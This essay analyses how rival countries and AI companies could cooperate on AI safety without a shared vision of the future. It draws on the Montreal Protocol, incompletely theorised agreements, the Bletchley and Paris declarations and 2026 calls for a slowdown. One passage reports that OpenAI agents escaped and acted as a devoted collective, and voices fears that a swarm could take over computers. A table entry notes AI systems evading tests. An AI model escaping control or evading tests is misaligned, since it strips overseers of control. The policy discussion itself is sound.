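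The danger was skin cancer and other harm from stronger sunlight. Nobody knew of a precise amount of CFCs at which disaster would begin, and scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first two dozen governments to sign agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They left open whether to go further and arranged to review the evidence every few years. In 1990 they decided to phase out these CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries do the same. Every country has since joined.

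Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the treaty's success to its trade restrictions, which barred members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, a government lost more by staying out than it gained by letting others do the work, so each wanted to join as long as it expected the others to. Their second example is a treaty that reduced oil pollution by setting technical standards for tankers. The more countries adopted the standards, the more worthwhile it became for the rest to adopt them.

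Neither treaty required a vision of the good society. A comparable AI agreement might let countries buy advanced chips only if they accepted inspections. The comparison has limits, because chemical companies could profit by selling substitutes for CFCs, and nobody expected to dominate the world by producing CFCs. A country that thought superintelligence would give it lasting supremacy might accept a very large loss of trade to get it.

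### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Governments in Montreal could also have had quite different motives. A health minister worried about cancer and an industry minister who wanted to sell substitutes could both vote for the same limit. In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people who disagree about fundamental values agree on a concrete measure and leave their reasons out of the agreement. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God created it and another because it might yield a medicine, but both can support the same law.

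Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Researchers working on present harms, such as biased hiring software, were often at odds with those worried about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could cooperate on particular policies without giving up their own views. Compulsory outside testing is an obvious candidate, since testers could check whether the same model discriminates and whether it helps people make biological weapons.

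Later campaigns have brought together even less likely allies. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Trade unionists and evangelical pastors probably have different ideas of the good life, but both oppose letting AI control how people live.

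These coalitions are strong evidence that people can oppose a danger together without a shared vision. They are weaker evidence about rivals, because Bannon and Rice, who are political opponents, did not have to stop building anything to sign.

### What the AI declarations describe

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a statement that advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together but left each country to make its own policy. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies each promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, but they did not agree on a common threshold.

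In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, issued a *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviors and uses to prohibit. A year later, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for compulsory testing before release and suggested exploring a new international institution that could set standards and help verify them.

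The most recent text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which French president Emmanuel Macron arranged. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

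| Text | Dangers named | Future described |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | More wellbeing, peace and prosperity |
| Red lines call, 2025 | Engineered pandemics, manipulation, mass unemployment and others | Greater human wellbeing |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Human obsolescence, loss of freedom, extinction | Health and prosperity from AI tools |
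| Call for Control, 2026 | AI systems that evade tests and break into real computers | Better lives, science and economies |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Safe, useful AI that is available to all |

All five texts describe a good future in only a sentence or two. None explains who would own the most capable systems or what people would live on if AI did their jobs. The dangers are described more specifically, and the later texts draw on events that had already happened. The futures are nearly identical, so they can't explain why different people signed different texts. The differences in what signatories had to do are a better explanation. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, where they promised very little.

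The "shared vision" in the Paris Call consists of three points of agreement about procedure: predictable regulation, quick results on matters such as transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous testing. The signatories promised to develop a common way of evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting their models down.

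These promises are useful, but they leave developers a lot of discretion. Developers agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate". The text contains no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the text sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. CeSIA had helped organise the call for red lines, whose deadline was then about seven weeks away.

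Stanciuc also notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

### Nine hours in September

The company leaders' calls to slow down are the closest thing in AI to cooperation between direct competitors. They began in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement mentions a "dramatically better future" in its first sentence but doesn't describe it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

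In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

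*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the benefits of AI, but the two things that changed Amodei's mind were both dangers. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's escaped agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet. He also thought the extra time would now be useful because researchers can learn about deception and loss of control from current models, whereas earlier ones were too simple for them to learn much.

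The timing suggests that shared danger mattered more. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all been describing wonderful futures for a year or more, and they kept racing. They called for a slowdown together only after a frightening summer. Their visions alone hadn't been enough to make them slow down, though they may have given the leaders more reason to fear a disaster by helping them picture what it would destroy.

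Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they could catch a company breaking its commitments.

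The proposals left open the hardest question of how fast is too fast. Amodei suggested that governments start with narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI systems would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

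On 23 September, Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) compares their speeches. Altman described a future in which people remain at the centre of decisions and AI helps individuals realise their potential. Amodei talked about a possible new tool for gene therapy. They could recommend much the same safeguards without describing the same future. Both wanted ways to measure what the most advanced models can do, and both warned about losing control of them.

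In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested that AI companies define success as airlines do, by being on time and going years without a crash. Competitors could easily share this vision of sorts because it leaves people free to choose their own goals.

### Why are the promises so weak?

AI rivals might have made only weak promises because they lack a shared vision, because their interests conflict, or because they can't check whether the others comply. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

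The Paris Call doesn't fit the idea that differing visions are the main obstacle to cooperation, because companies that want similar futures would then tend to sign together. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, yet a few weeks later their leaders were arguing in public about how much control people should give to AI. Google didn't sign, even though Hassabis had supported the September call for a slowdown and had suggested international inspectors, which goes further than anything in the Paris text. Google may have had unpublished reasons, but a different idea of the good future is unlikely to be one of them.

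Conflicting interests explain more. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking share sales, according to ABC News, although OpenAI said it would wait. The White House didn't want to lose its lead over China, and Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. China dismissed the slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which a Chinese official could read as asking China to stay behind.

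Checking what rivals are doing is also hard, though mainly between countries. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but a company can train a dangerous model with the same chips and data centres it uses for ordinary work, as EM360Tech points out. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the technical tools to slow progress deliberately. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgent. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's copy doesn't include the word, and neither version sets up a way for one country to inspect another.

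In 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons completely, but without inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, even though its leaders had as much reason as anyone to fear an epidemic. Amodei considers a ban on using AI to make such weapons the easiest to agree on, but it could fail in the same way if nobody can check whether countries are obeying it.

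Within a single country, the difficulty of checking compliance is much less of an excuse. The American government could send inspectors to a data centre in Texas much as it sends supervisors into banks, a precedent Amodei mentions. If it doesn't require inspections, the most likely reasons are that officials don't think the danger justifies them or fear that China would gain. That fear connects two of the explanations, because a government that could see its rival slowing down would have less reason to keep racing. But even perfect inspections wouldn't persuade China to accept a deal that kept it permanently behind.

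Disagreement about the future may matter more when a slowdown is supposed to end. A campaigner who wants a lasting ban on superintelligence and a company that wants to build it carefully can both support going slower for a year. If safety research then catches up, the company will want to speed up again and the campaigner will not. Governments handled a similar disagreement over CFCs by halving CFC use first and deciding about a complete ban later, when they had better evidence. AI companies could do the same, although after a year they would also know more about which of them was likely to win.
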